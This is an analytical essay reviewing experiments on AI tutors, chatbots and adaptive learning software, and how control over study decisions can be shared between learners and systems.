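The best-known experiments that take a system's help away from learners involve chatbots. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran one at a large high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

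The students first practised with their notes and textbook. One group had nothing else. A second group could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to the language model GPT-4. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but followed instructions, written with teachers' input, to give hints instead of answers. Everyone then took an exam without any help.

| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice | Exam without AI |
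|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | Most of the loss disappeared |

A 17 per cent loss would lower a student's exam score from 60 to about 50. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. Both chatbots used the same model with students at the same school, so the safeguards are the likely reason for the difference in results. The safeguards prevented harm, but even a 127 per cent improvement in practice did not lead to a clear improvement in the exam.

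This is strong evidence that a chatbot can stop students from learning the maths they are working on, but we can infer little from it about whether they became worse at directing their own study. A student who copies answers might learn less maths and still plan her revision as well as she did before.

### Giving up after the help disappears

Persistence is closer to self-direction, because a learner who studies alone has to decide whether to keep going when a problem is hard. Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University led three randomised experiments that measured persistence, with 1,222 American adults recruited online (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*).

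In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and immediately get the right answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay. The second experiment repeated this with a better design, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test.

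| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved, after losing AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after losing AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI assistant could solve those problems by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a test everyone took before the AI appeared. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar that disappeared. The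 gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

The second experiment also asked people how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Never had access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

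People who asked for answers did worst, while those who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so asking for answers may not have caused their worse results. Those who ignored the assistant solved 89 per cent of the final problems, against 77 per cent for those who never had it, although both groups had practised without AI. Having the assistant available is unlikely to explain that gap, so those who ignored it were probably more capable or more determined to begin with. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been less determined. The groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, but such a short test could miss a real difference.

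Grace Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner, though the experiments tested neither. After getting answers in seconds, people may feel that ordinary work takes too long. They may also have missed the chance to find out what they can do unaided. The second possibility matters more for planning, because a learner who doesn't know what she can do will find it hard to decide what to practise.

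They also lasted only about 13 to 15 minutes, and the final problems came immediately after participants lost access to the AI. The effect could build up over months of use or be gone by the next morning. Skipping an unrewarded fraction problem in an online survey is also different from giving up on something one wants to learn, and a student who does the first may still work for hours on a problem that will be on her exam.

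### Planning and checking with ChatGPT

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, looked at planning and checking directly. In their study, 117 university students spent two hours reading and writing an essay about education in 2035. They wrote in English, their second language, and then had an hour to revise. During the revision, one group could consult ChatGPT, which could give advice but not write the essay. A second group could consult a human expert in academic writing, a third could use a set of automatic writing checks, and a fourth had no extra help.

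Students with ChatGPT improved their essays by about two points more than each of the other groups. They did not learn significantly more about the essay's subject or do better on a test that applied similar ideas to healthcare.

The researchers also used clicks, keystrokes and mouse movements to infer what students were doing. For example, they counted scrolling through the instructions as working out what the task required. Students with ChatGPT planned and monitored their work about as often as students without help, and they looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often. But they read less of the source material, and they tended to move back and forth between using ChatGPT, revising their text and evaluating it. Students without help more often went from revising to the source material or the instructions.

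Fan, Tang and colleagues warn that this pattern may be a sign of "metacognitive laziness", a habit of letting a tool do the planning and checking. Their evidence is weak. Students given an hour to revise with an adviser can reasonably consult it repeatedly, and those with ChatGPT were more likely to go from planning to reading, which looks like purposeful study. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* overstates these results when it describes the links between planning, monitoring and evaluation as having collapsed. The students never had to write a second essay without ChatGPT, so nobody knows whether they would have planned it any worse.

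A related concern is that people who hand over planning and checking will feel less in control and lose interest. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) makes this argument and cites a study in which undergraduates who often used chatbots reported less autonomy in their learning than those who rarely did. The difference could also arise because students who find it hard to study alone use chatbots more. In the essay experiment, which assigned ChatGPT at random, the groups reported about the same interest and enjoyment.

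AI might also help people learn to regulate their study. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* examined AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students. The AI gave guidance on strategy and reflection but could not supply answers. The study concludes that AI used this way can help students regulate their learning, but it calls for longer follow-up to see whether the benefit lasts.

### A university tutor that few students used

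A much longer trial seems at first to show serious harm. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Jing Liu's team (separate from Grace Liu's) randomly chose half the instructors to add an AI tutor to their courses. The tutor, built on GPT-4o, answered questions using course materials the instructors had selected.

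Within the same course, students whose instructors offered the AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in sections without it. Their participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments was also 0.90 standard deviations lower. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a less certain drop in grades of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses. It also reports that 74 per cent of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 per cent were for practice or test preparation, and under 1 per cent were for feedback on students' own work.

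These figures seem to describe students who let a chatbot do their thinking, but very few of them used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened the tutor, and about 40 per cent of those did so just once. If the tutor harmed only the people who used it, the average loss per user would have to be

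0.29 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 per cent, in many cases after a single session, so reliance on the tutor can't plausibly explain most of the result. Instructors might have changed how they taught once the tutor was available, or the 15 with the tutor might have differed by chance from the 15 without it. Students in both groups could also use other AI tools. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, as saying "we don't have clear findings from the study". The university has not yet made the tutor more widely available.

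The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring that makes students do the work. By default, the software answered directly. It also had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but Bartanen notes that only two instructors were using it at the end of the term.

### What the successful trials did differently

Other trials have found clear benefits. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led work with a Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. Stronger students gained the most. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (plausible range 0.06 to 0.59) when instructors designed their own uses of AI. Most of those scores came from supervised paper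 exams, so students could not have used AI to answer.

| Trial | Time with AI | Who led its use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Four 90-minute sessions | Students | Exam scores 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Four 90-minute sessions | Students, with hints that teachers helped design | Little or no loss |
| Grace Liu and colleagues | Under 15 minutes | Participants | Fewer problems solved |
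| Jing Liu and colleagues | One semester | Students, if they chose to use it | Grades 0.37 SD lower, for unclear reasons |
| Google DeepMind | Eight weeks | Teachers | Scores 0.26 SD higher |
| 19 universities | University courses | Instructors | Scores 0.32 SD higher |

The most convincing explanation for these differences is whether students get hints or answers, since Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to one or the other. Leadership by a teacher could also explain them, because teachers can choose suitable tasks, notice who is copying and make sure students use the software. But the trials also differ in country, subject, age and model, so we can't tell from the table how much of the benefit came from the teacher.

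Results from American schools suggest the same, though the evidence is weaker. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes another study by Jing Liu, in which 6,000 Arizona pupils could use an AI maths tutor called Goblins on problems their teachers set. The half who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. The researchers did not randomly assign pupils to use Goblins, so the keener pupils may simply have done more problems.

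Students can also benefit without a teacher leading every step. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), 334 university students prepared for an exam that rewarded good results. Some had only a textbook, some had to read on their own before using an AI tutor, and some could use the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations. These students had a reason to learn the material, while the adults in Grace Liu's experiments were paid the same whether or not they solved the problems. This difference in incentives may be as important as the design of the chatbot.

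The timing of the test matters more than how long people use AI. Duration doesn't explain the pattern by itself, since short and long trials have each produced mixed results. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that required students to get three maths problems right in a row. More students reached three in a row, but the rule alone did not improve their results on a later test. The most encouraging later results came from combining the rule with AI help, although the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had already practised.

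### Handing over the work or handing over the choice

Nearly all the experiments in which people lose access to AI involve a chatbot that responds only when asked. SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026) notes that general-purpose AI tools depend on the user to start each interaction. If Maya has one open beside her homework, she still decides when to ask, what to ask and whether to trust the reply, though she may let it solve the problem. Her maths app roughly reverses these roles by choosing the problem and leaving her to solve it.

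A learner who copies answers could therefore lose practice at fractions, while one who always does the next exercise on the screen could lose practice at choosing what to study. The Turkish experiment is good evidence of the first loss, but it is not evidence against knowledge tracing or adaptive problem sequences. A tutor that sets problems without giving away the answers might even protect a pupil's maths while giving her no experience of planning.

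Using a chatbot takes some self-direction, and many students do not use them well. In the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor, Oreopoulos and Low found that 96 per cent of students tried the tutor at least once. But the median student sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A system that stepped in after a mistake might have helped these students more, but it would have decided for them when they needed help.

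In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors decided what to teach, planned the lessons, taught students by text and wrote the practice problems. Students preparing for the GRE, a test for entry to graduate courses, learned about as much from them as others did from human tutors. This is a strong result for system control. Students may become dependent on a system that plans their study, but they can also become dependent on human tutors, who plan lessons for them too. It remains unknown whether either group could have planned the next month of study alone.

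Very few studies measure learners' ability to direct their own study. Most of the results above are test scores, grades or problems solved, and the essay experiment recorded planning only while help was available. *AIED's Unfinished Mission* treats the lasting effect of self-regulation support as an open research problem, including whether learners keep the skills when they return to AI tools without that support.

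The Dutch studies include a simple way to measure at least part of this ability. In the 2019 experiment, pupils practised three arithmetic skills over three lessons, then spent a fourth lesson on whatever they thought they needed most. Researchers could run a lesson like the fourth one after a term in which software had chosen all the practice for some classes, while pupils in other classes had regularly chosen their own. With the recommendations switched off, the researchers could see which pupils chose to practise their weakest skills. They would also need to test everyone's arithmetic, because pupils who had become better at choosing might still have learned less maths.

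## How can learner and system share control?

Pupils can practise choosing what to study only if the software leaves some choices to them. Under shared control, the system makes some decisions about study and the learner makes others. Designers can then have the system make the choices that beginners tend to make badly, while still letting them make others. Researchers have tried several ways of dividing the decisions, mostly in school maths.

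### Who picks the next problem

For *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery Shape Student Desires*, Borchers, Ooge and colleagues (2025) designed three versions of an app for practising linear equations. All three use knowledge tracing to estimate how well a pupil has mastered each skill.

| Design | What the learner picks | What the system picks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system control | Nothing | The next problem |
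| Shared control | A skill to practise | A problem that uses that skill |
| Full learner control | The next problem | Nothing |

Maya's fractions app has full system control, so it chooses the problem ¾ − ⅓ for her. Under shared control, she might choose "subtracting fractions" from a list of eight skills, and the app would choose a problem on that skill. Under full learner control, she would look through perhaps 60 problems and pick ¾ − ⅓ herself.

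Maya needs a rough idea of where she is weak to choose a skill, but to choose a problem she also has to recognise which skills it involves before solving it. This is hard for a beginner, whereas software can easily do it if its designers have labelled every problem. Borchers and colleagues also cite earlier research in which too much choice overloaded learners, which is another reason to offer eight skills rather than 60 problems.

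The shared design also lets the system limit the effect of a poor choice. In the simulation by Noh and colleagues, the most cautious learners kept picking skills they had already mastered. When the system favoured harder problems within the chosen skill, their surplus practice on equations fell from 30.3 to 2.0. The same approach barely helped on graph problems, where surplus practice stayed at about 25 or more. Blocking mastered skills worked for both equations and graphs.

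A pupil can see that a skill is blocked, but she may not notice when the software starts giving her harder problems. If Maya picks addition because she is tired and wants something easy, and the app gives her its hardest addition problem without telling her, she has chosen the topic but not the difficulty. Noh and colleagues leave open whether learners would notice such limits, and warn that very prominent ones could undermine learners' sense of autonomy.

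### Seeing and correcting the estimates

A learner needs to know how she is doing before she chooses a skill. An open learner model can give her four levels of access to the system's estimates, each giving her more authority than the last. Suppose Maya has answered two subtraction problems correctly by copying a procedure she doesn't understand, and the app now estimates her mastery at 94.5 per cent.

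1. **See.** A bar shows Maya the 94.5 per cent. She learns what the app has concluded, but she can't do anything about it.
2. **Question.** She taps the bar and finds the two answers behind the estimate. She can now tell that the app knows nothing about the copying.
3. **Negotiate.** She tells the app that the estimate is too high, and it offers her two more problems without hints. If she gets both wrong, knowledge tracing with the values from her earlier session lowers the estimate to about 32 per cent.
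4. **Edit.** She drags the bar down to 30 per cent herself, and the app accepts her figure without asking for evidence.

Editing gives Maya the most authority, but it makes her judgement final, and pupils of her age often misjudge their own progress. A pupil who wants to be finished could drag every bar to 100. Negotiation protects against this, because the learner can start a correction but has to back it up. Researchers have built both "negotiated" and "persuadable" learner models. In any of these versions, a changed estimate matters only if the system uses it to pick the next exercise. Otherwise, Maya could edit her bar and still be moved on to division.

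This kind of control may also affect how much learners trust a system. Borchers and colleagues cite a 2023 study of adolescents, *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, by Jeroen Ooge, Leen Dereu and Katrien Verbert. They take it as evidence that letting learners steer an e-learning platform's recommendations can increase their trust in it, especially when the platform shows them what their steering changed. An earlier study by Ooge and others found that visual explanations could raise high-school students' initial trust in recommended exercises.

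More trust is useful only if the recommendations are good. Borchers and colleagues also mention teachers who preferred their own expertise to the explanations when an AI that wrote the incorrect options for multiple-choice questions performed badly. A fourteen-year-old has less expertise, so an attractive display could just as well make her accept a poor exercise. To test this, researchers could have the platform recommend some plainly unsuitable exercises and count how many of them learners reject.

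### Two classroom experiments with an equation tutor

The best evidence on whether these designs help pupils learn comes from Yanjin Long and Vincent Aleven of Carnegie Mellon University. In their 2013 study, *Supporting Students' Self-Regulated Learning with an Open Learner Model*, 62 seventh-graders in Pittsburgh used an equation tutor for five 41-minute lessons. The tutor had five levels of equations, from x + 5 = 7 to 2(x + 1) + 1 = 5.

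The researchers randomly assigned each pupil to one of four versions. Two versions had an open learner model. After each problem, the tutor asked pupils how well they could solve problems of that level, whether they had mastered it and which skill was weakest. The bars appeared and moved to the new estimates only after pupils had answered, so they could compare their own judgement with the tutor's. Two versions, one with the learner model and one without, let pupils choose the level of their next problem. Once a pupil had mastered a level, its button disappeared, and everybody had to master all five. Pupils could therefore choose the order of their work, but they couldn't skip a level or decide when to stop.

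The table shows average percentage scores for the 56 pupils who finished all five levels. Pupils solved equations in the procedural questions, and the conceptual questions tested whether they understood the ideas behind the equations.

| Version | Procedural, before | Procedural, after | Conceptual, before | Conceptual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner model, pupil picks level | 43.9 | 71.1 | 48.3 | 51.5 |
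| Learner model, fixed order | 55.5 | 68.4 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| No learner model, pupil picks level | 35.8 | 62.5 | 39.1 | 35.7 |
| No learner model, fixed order | 49.0 | 63.4 | 43.6 | 46.2 |

Pupils with the learner model did significantly better on the final test, and Long and Aleven knew of no earlier experiment that had shown this for a tutoring system. But the benefit looks smaller once we take the starting scores into account. On the conceptual questions, these pupils started 6 percentage points ahead and finished about 12 points ahead. On the procedural questions, they were about 7 points ahead both before and after. The starting gaps were small enough to be due to chance, but the comparison of final scores did not adjust for them. We also cannot separate the effect of the bars from that of the self-assessment questions that came before them, and Long and Aleven think the self-assessment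 produced much of the benefit.

Choosing the level had no significant effect on final scores. The pupils who chose started about 12 points behind on procedural questions but caught up completely. That is encouraging, but each group had only about 14 pupils, and those who start lower have more room to improve. The pupils who chose also needed slightly fewer problems to master everything (about 34 on average, compared with 38), though this could be chance too. A cautious reading is that letting pupils choose the order did no visible harm.

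*Enhancing learning outcomes through self-regulated learning support with an Open Learner Model* (Long and Aleven, 2017) reports a second experiment, with about 240 pupils. This time neither the learner model nor the choice of problems helped on its own, although the researchers had expected both to. The learner model did help pupils who also shared control over which problems they did. This makes sense, because a bar that shows a weakness is more useful to someone who can act on it. But the researchers had not predicted this combined effect, and the smaller first experiment had not found it, so the finding needs another trial before a school relies on it.

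The result also differs from that of the Python course, where skill bars and recommendations had almost no added benefit for learners with free choice. This may be because an unwise choice did little harm in the equation tutor, where pupils had to master every level eventually.

Long and Aleven also tried making the equation tutor more like a video game. Pupils earned stars for solving a problem well and could redo it to earn more. *An Integrated Platform for Studying Learning with Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, Borchers and colleagues, 2025) reports that this combination harmed learning. Game elements don't always harm learning, and the same paper describes a playful algebra tutor that improved both learning and engagement. But redoing a finished problem for stars lets a pupil raise her score without seeing anything new.

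### When pupils start to manage their own scores

Mastery bars can have a similar effect. Borchers and colleagues showed mock-ups of their equation app to six American middle-school pupils in hour-long online interviews. Each pupil tried six designs, which covered the three levels of control with and without "what-if" explanations. The explanations previewed how the bars would move if the pupil got every step of a problem wrong, got them all right or did as well as usual.

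The pupils strongly preferred having some control. They wanted easier work when they were tired, and practice that matched their homework or the next test. One said they would let the app choose on good maths days and pick something easier on bad ones. But three liked recommendations because they wouldn't always know what to select, and one thought the tutor should "force you to do something good" if a pupil kept picking sums like 1 + 1. Most seemed content to choose the skill and let the app find the problem.

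Once they saw the bars, many learners began planning around the numbers. Four of the six often made choices to avoid a drop. One was always worried that "I'm gonna go down to 0 or something if I do bad". Another expected to "never select that again" if the app predicted a fall. Others favoured a skill they had nearly finished, or one they had already mastered because it would be easy.

Maya's estimates show how these aims lead to different choices. The table shows how one right or wrong answer would change each estimate. It uses the same knowledge-tracing values as before, with division added as a weak skill.

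| Skill | Now | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing fractions | 40.0% | 77.5% | 16.9% |
| Subtracting fractions | 94.5% | 98.9% | 71.6% |
| Adding fractions | 98.9% | 99.8% | 92.4% |

If Maya wants to improve, she will choose division, where a right answer adds 37.5 points. If she wants to finish something, she will choose subtraction, where one right answer takes that bar past 95 per cent. If she wants to avoid a loss, she will choose addition, which she already knows. The designers added the bars to inform her, but she may now choose topics to protect her scores, and so optimise the proxy metric herself.

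The way the app presents the numbers seems to affect which skills pupils choose. Pupils who saw only the bars tended to choose their weaker skills, while the what-if previews drew them towards their stronger ones. Borchers and colleagues welcome this shift, because pupils reach mastery faster on nearly mastered skills and success may keep anxious pupils going. Noh and colleagues' simulation partly supports them. On equations, favouring nearly mastered skills was the second most wasteful strategy, but it wasted far less than avoiding losses did. A preview that encourages pupils to finish nearly mastered skills may therefore be harmless, but one that makes them afraid to practise a weak skill does harm.

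Six interviews can't show how common any of this is. The pupils described what they would do with a mock-up, and nobody checked what they did over a real term of homework. They all saw the designs in the same order, so their choices may have changed partly because they got used to the app. The bars also didn't show how often a pupil had practised a skill, so a low bar could mean that the pupil found the skill hard or just hadn't tried it yet. Telling pupils which it is might reduce some of the fear without removing the information.

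### A choice of pictures for seven-year-olds

Designers can avoid bad choices by letting children choose only things that don't affect the exercise. *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 265 children aged seven and eight in 24 classes around Bordeaux. The children played a shopping game on tablets for three half-hour sessions over two weeks. They dragged notes and coins to pay the right price as customers and gave change as shopkeepers.

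| Version | Who picks the exercise | Who picks the objects for sale | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | Designers | Software | 62 |
| Fixed sequence with choice | Designers | Child, from two options | 59 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | Software | 76 |
| Algorithm with choice | Algorithm | Child, from two options | 68 |

The fixed sequence had 27 activities in order of difficulty, and a child moved on after getting three out of four exercises right. The algorithm was a bandit that looked for the activities on which a child was improving fastest. It took the child's recent attempts at an activity, split them into an earlier and a later half, and calculated

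learning progress = success rate in the later half − success rate in the earlier half

Suppose a boy has made eight attempts at each of three activities. He got all eight right when paying in whole euros and none right when paying in cents, so his progress in both is 0. When giving change, he got one of the first four right and three of the last four, so his progress is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The algorithm will mostly give him exercises on giving change, because he has already mastered the first activity and the second is still too hard for him.

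It doesn't do so every time. Each activity has a weight that blends old and new measurements of progress, and

chance of picking an activity = (1 − γ) × its share of the total weight + γ ÷ number of activities

where γ sets how much the algorithm explores. If the weights are 0.5 for giving change and 0.1 for each of the others, and γ is 0.2, the boy gets change-giving 64 per cent of the time and each of the others 18 per cent. An activity that was too hard on Monday therefore gets another chance on Thursday. A teaching expert also sets rules for which activities are available, so a child has to make some progress with simple purchases before the harder ones open up.

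When the algorithm chose the exercises, children's average score on a 20-point test rose from 6.74 to 9.38. With the fixed sequence, it rose from 6.83 to 8.36, a gain about 1.1 points smaller. Children who chose objects improved more than those who did not when the algorithm chose the exercises, but less when the sequence was fixed. Clément and colleagues suggest that choosing objects distracts children when the exercises don't suit them, though the trial did not measure distraction.

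The evidence for this difference is weak. If choosing objects had the same effect in both versions, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5 times in 100 (p = 0.049). The published statistics also contradict one another. The paper gives an F value, which compares the size of an effect with the variation between children, of 17.3, and that would mean a p value far below 0.001. But the published effect size of 0.015 implies

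F = 261 × 0.015 ÷ (1 − 0.015) ≈ 4.0

which does fit a p value of 0.049. The same check on the algorithm's advantage gives an F value of 9.2 where the paper has 40.1, and 9.2 fits the published p value of 0.003. The F values are therefore probably misprints and the weaker results correct.

The researchers also assigned whole classes to versions, to keep children from comparing versions, but analysed the children as if they were independent. Pupils in one class share a teacher and tend to improve together. If a tenth of the variation in their improvement came from differences between classes, 265 children in classes of about 11 would provide only as much information as about 130 independent children. The p value for the effect of choosing objects would rise to roughly 0.16, while the algorithm's advantage would still be significant at about 0.03. Another weakness is that the analysis left out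 147 of the 414 children who took the first test, because they had missed a session or the final test.

Children enjoyed choosing. On a scale of feelings that ran from −600 to 600 over the four sessions, those with a choice averaged 426 and those without one 339. The two groups did not differ significantly on a motivation questionnaire.

It is hard to call this learner agency, because a child who picked a ball instead of a book would get the same sum. Clément and colleagues designed it that way because young children often lack the knowledge to judge which exercise they need. That is a reasonable decision for seven-year-olds, and it resembles the earlier experiments in which children chose the details of a story. But it means the trial tested system control with a cosmetic choice added. The same software could be used to test shared control, because the algorithm picks the type of exercise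 first and its difficulty afterwards. Designers could let the child decide whether to be the customer or the shopkeeper and leave the difficulty to the algorithm.

### Plans that wait for approval

Language models make another division of control possible, in which the software drafts a whole study plan and the learner decides whether to follow it. In *LearnMate²*, Wang, Lee and Mutlu (2026) built such a system for online courses. The learner describes her goals, free time, preferred pace and desired content, and the system turns these into a calendar. It answers her questions about the course material while she studies and quizzes her after each session. She can then ask for an adjusted plan, which might give more time to a topic she found hard. In the study, participants could accept, modify or reject the changes.

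Sixteen adults tried LearnMate² and, for comparison, Khan Academy with Google's Gemini chatbot. They scored higher with LearnMate² on both history quizzes, 13.4 to 10.9 out of 15 on one and 7.9 to 5.9 out of 10 on the other. These scores are not evidence for leaving the decision to the learner, because participants took the quizzes before the step of adjusting their plans. The help during study is a more likely cause, although an earlier test of that help with a dozen people found no significant difference.

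In the interviews, five participants preferred to plan together with the system, partly because they didn't trust an AI to understand their needs. Ten liked having less planning to do, and one of them said approvingly that students want software "doing the thinking for me". Some wanted both. One participant liked to treat the plan as a rough outline and fine-tune it, but also said it was easier to let the system adjust things when they felt lazy.

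An accept button gives a learner authority over her plan, but she may press it without reading the plan. To learn anything about planning, she would have to compare the proposal with what she knows about her week. Designers could encourage that comparison by showing her two plans with different trade-offs, or by asking her for a rough plan before showing the system's. Wang and colleagues could also count how often people modify or reject a proposal, since the system has nearly full control in practice if users accept everything.

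Support can also fade, so that the learner takes over decisions as she gets better at them. Maya's app might choose her exercises in September and explain each choice, offer her three suitable skills in November, and let her choose freely in January while pointing out anything she has neglected. Long and Aleven describe an older tutoring system for SQL, a database language, that moved from choosing problems itself to letting students choose. Lower-performing students learned with it, but there was no significant difference in the experiment between this arrangement and full control by either the system or the student.

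Noh and colleagues similarly propose limiting choice only for learners whose habits waste their time. A pupil who works on her weak skills would never find a button blocked. In both cases, somebody has to decide when a learner is ready for more control, and if the software does, the learner still doesn't control the most important decision.

### An AI that decides when to reflect

Fan and colleagues studied this problem with ChatWise, a browser extension that members of their team developed to protect learners' agency while they use ChatGPT. ChatWise reads each prompt a student writes and gives her advice on how she is studying. If she asks for options, for example, it might ask what she has already considered. ChatGPT still answers as usual. In an earlier field study, students wrote high-quality prompts more than twice as often with ChatWise, though better prompts don't necessarily mean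 better learning.

Eighteen graduate students at a European technical university took part in a workshop in late spring 2026. They either reviewed a research paper or solved two easy programming problems, first with ChatGPT alone and then with ChatWise added. Afterwards they discussed what had helped or annoyed them and sketched improvements. Fan and colleagues analysed these sketches along with 174 written comments and 185 prompts and ChatWise's replies to them.

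Some students valued the interruptions, and one said that ChatWise helped them "snap out of autopilot mode". Others found it misjudged them. A student who had already solved a programming problem wanted ChatGPT's help with a small formatting error and got a red warning about asking for direct assistance. Another followed ChatWise's advice to break a problem into steps, and ChatWise then flagged the steps as a problem. Students tended to ignore its advice when they wanted complete code or a full draft, which is when it might have mattered most, but also when they only wanted to change some wording.

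Fan and colleagues identify four tensions in these experiences and propose five design criteria in response.

| Tension | What students reported | Proposed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance or reflection | Warnings about requests they considered reasonable | Guidance that takes account of the conversation and that learners can dispute |
| Immediate intervention or space for self-regulation | Little reason to reflect once ChatGPT had answered, and advice that vanished before they needed it | Learners control when they reflect; advice stays available to revisit |
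| Visibility or competition for attention | Advice that disappeared too quickly, or covered the prompt window | Advice stays small and at the edge until a learner opens it |
| System adaptation or user control | Advice too basic for their level | Learners can inspect and change how the system adapts to them |

The timing of the advice was the hardest to settle. One student pointed out that ChatWise was easy to ignore once ChatGPT had given the answer, and 10 of the 17 individual sketches moved the advice to before the student sends a prompt. But an AI that steps in before every prompt delays every answer, even to trivial questions. This protects the student's control over her thinking but takes away some of her control over the task. Fan and colleagues therefore suggest offering advice at important moments and letting students go ahead, postpone it or return to it later.

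That gives students more authority, but it also lets them skip reflection when they most need it. A student who wants a finished essay at midnight will presumably skip it. The same objection applies to a teacher who makes pupils show their working, and most people accept that teachers may sometimes insist. But a teacher usually knows whether a pupil has already done the hard part, and ChatWise often failed to detect this. Fan and colleagues sum up the difficulty by asking "who regulates the regulator?"

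The criteria are proposals drawn from one short workshop, and Fan and colleagues say that designers still need to build and test them. The participants had backgrounds in fields such as AI and interface design, so they may have wanted more settings than most students would use. A useful first experiment would randomly assign students to a version of ChatWise that they can postpone or one that they can't, then compare how well the two groups handle a similar task a month later with ChatWise switched off.

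## Can agency be measured and built into what the system optimises?

Designers can only optimise what they measure, so a company that wanted its app to protect learner agency would first need a way to measure it. The company could then add that measure to the app's objective, or change the objective in another way that gives learners more control. Researchers have worked on both steps, but they have tested most of the new objectives on simulated people.

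### Clicks, persistence and feeling in control

A log of clicks records what a learner did but not what else she could have done. For example, Borchers and colleagues give three possible readings of frequent hint use. The learner may be gaming the system for answers, getting support that works, or responding to software that pushes help at her. Persistence is also ambiguous, since a learner who puts work off may be doing so deliberately.

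Better indicators would also record the learner's options. Borchers and colleagues suggest measuring whether she started an action, whether she could refuse or delay it, and how long she took to decide. For instance, the app could log each time Maya presses "not this one" and what she gets next. If she presses it ten times and gets another subtraction problem eight times, the button gives her little authority. But if she never presses it, no one could tell from the log whether she likes the recommendations, hasn't noticed the button or has given up on it.

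Surveys can help with this, but a learner's sense of control can differ from her actual control in either direction.

| | Her choice changes what she studies | Her choice changes nothing that matters |
|---|---|---|
| She feels in control | She picks division because of Thursday's test | She picks a cartoon guide and enjoys it |
| She does not feel in control | She has a menu of eight skills but doesn't understand their names | The next exercise opens by itself |

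Researchers need both a survey and a record of the app's rules, because a survey would give the same result for both cases in the top row, and a record of the rules would do so for both cases in the left-hand column.

### A questionnaire for university students

*Adapting Teaching and Learning in Higher Education Using Explainable Student Agency Analytics* (Heilala, Jääskelä and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey method called student agency analytics. During a course, students answer questions about their experience of it on the Agency of University Students scale, which covers eleven dimensions in three groups.

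| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Personal | Confidence as a learner; belief in one's competence in the subject |
| Relational | Trust in the teacher; the teacher's support; equal treatment |
| Participatory | Active participation; ease of participation; interest and usefulness; opportunities to influence the course; opportunities to make choices; support from other students |

Software then sorts students with similar answers into four profiles. The teacher sees the class average and how each profile differs from it, but not any individual's answers. The teacher can then adjust the rest of the course. For example, if one profile scored low only on opportunities to make choices, the teacher might offer two versions of the next assignment.

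Only two of the scale's eleven dimensions directly concern influence and choice, while the others cover things that help a student act. Including them is reasonable, because a student who doesn't trust her teacher may never use the choices she has. But averaging all eleven into a single agency score would be a mistake. If ratings of trust, support and equal treatment each rose by one point while ratings of influence and choice each fell by one, the average would still rise by 0.09.

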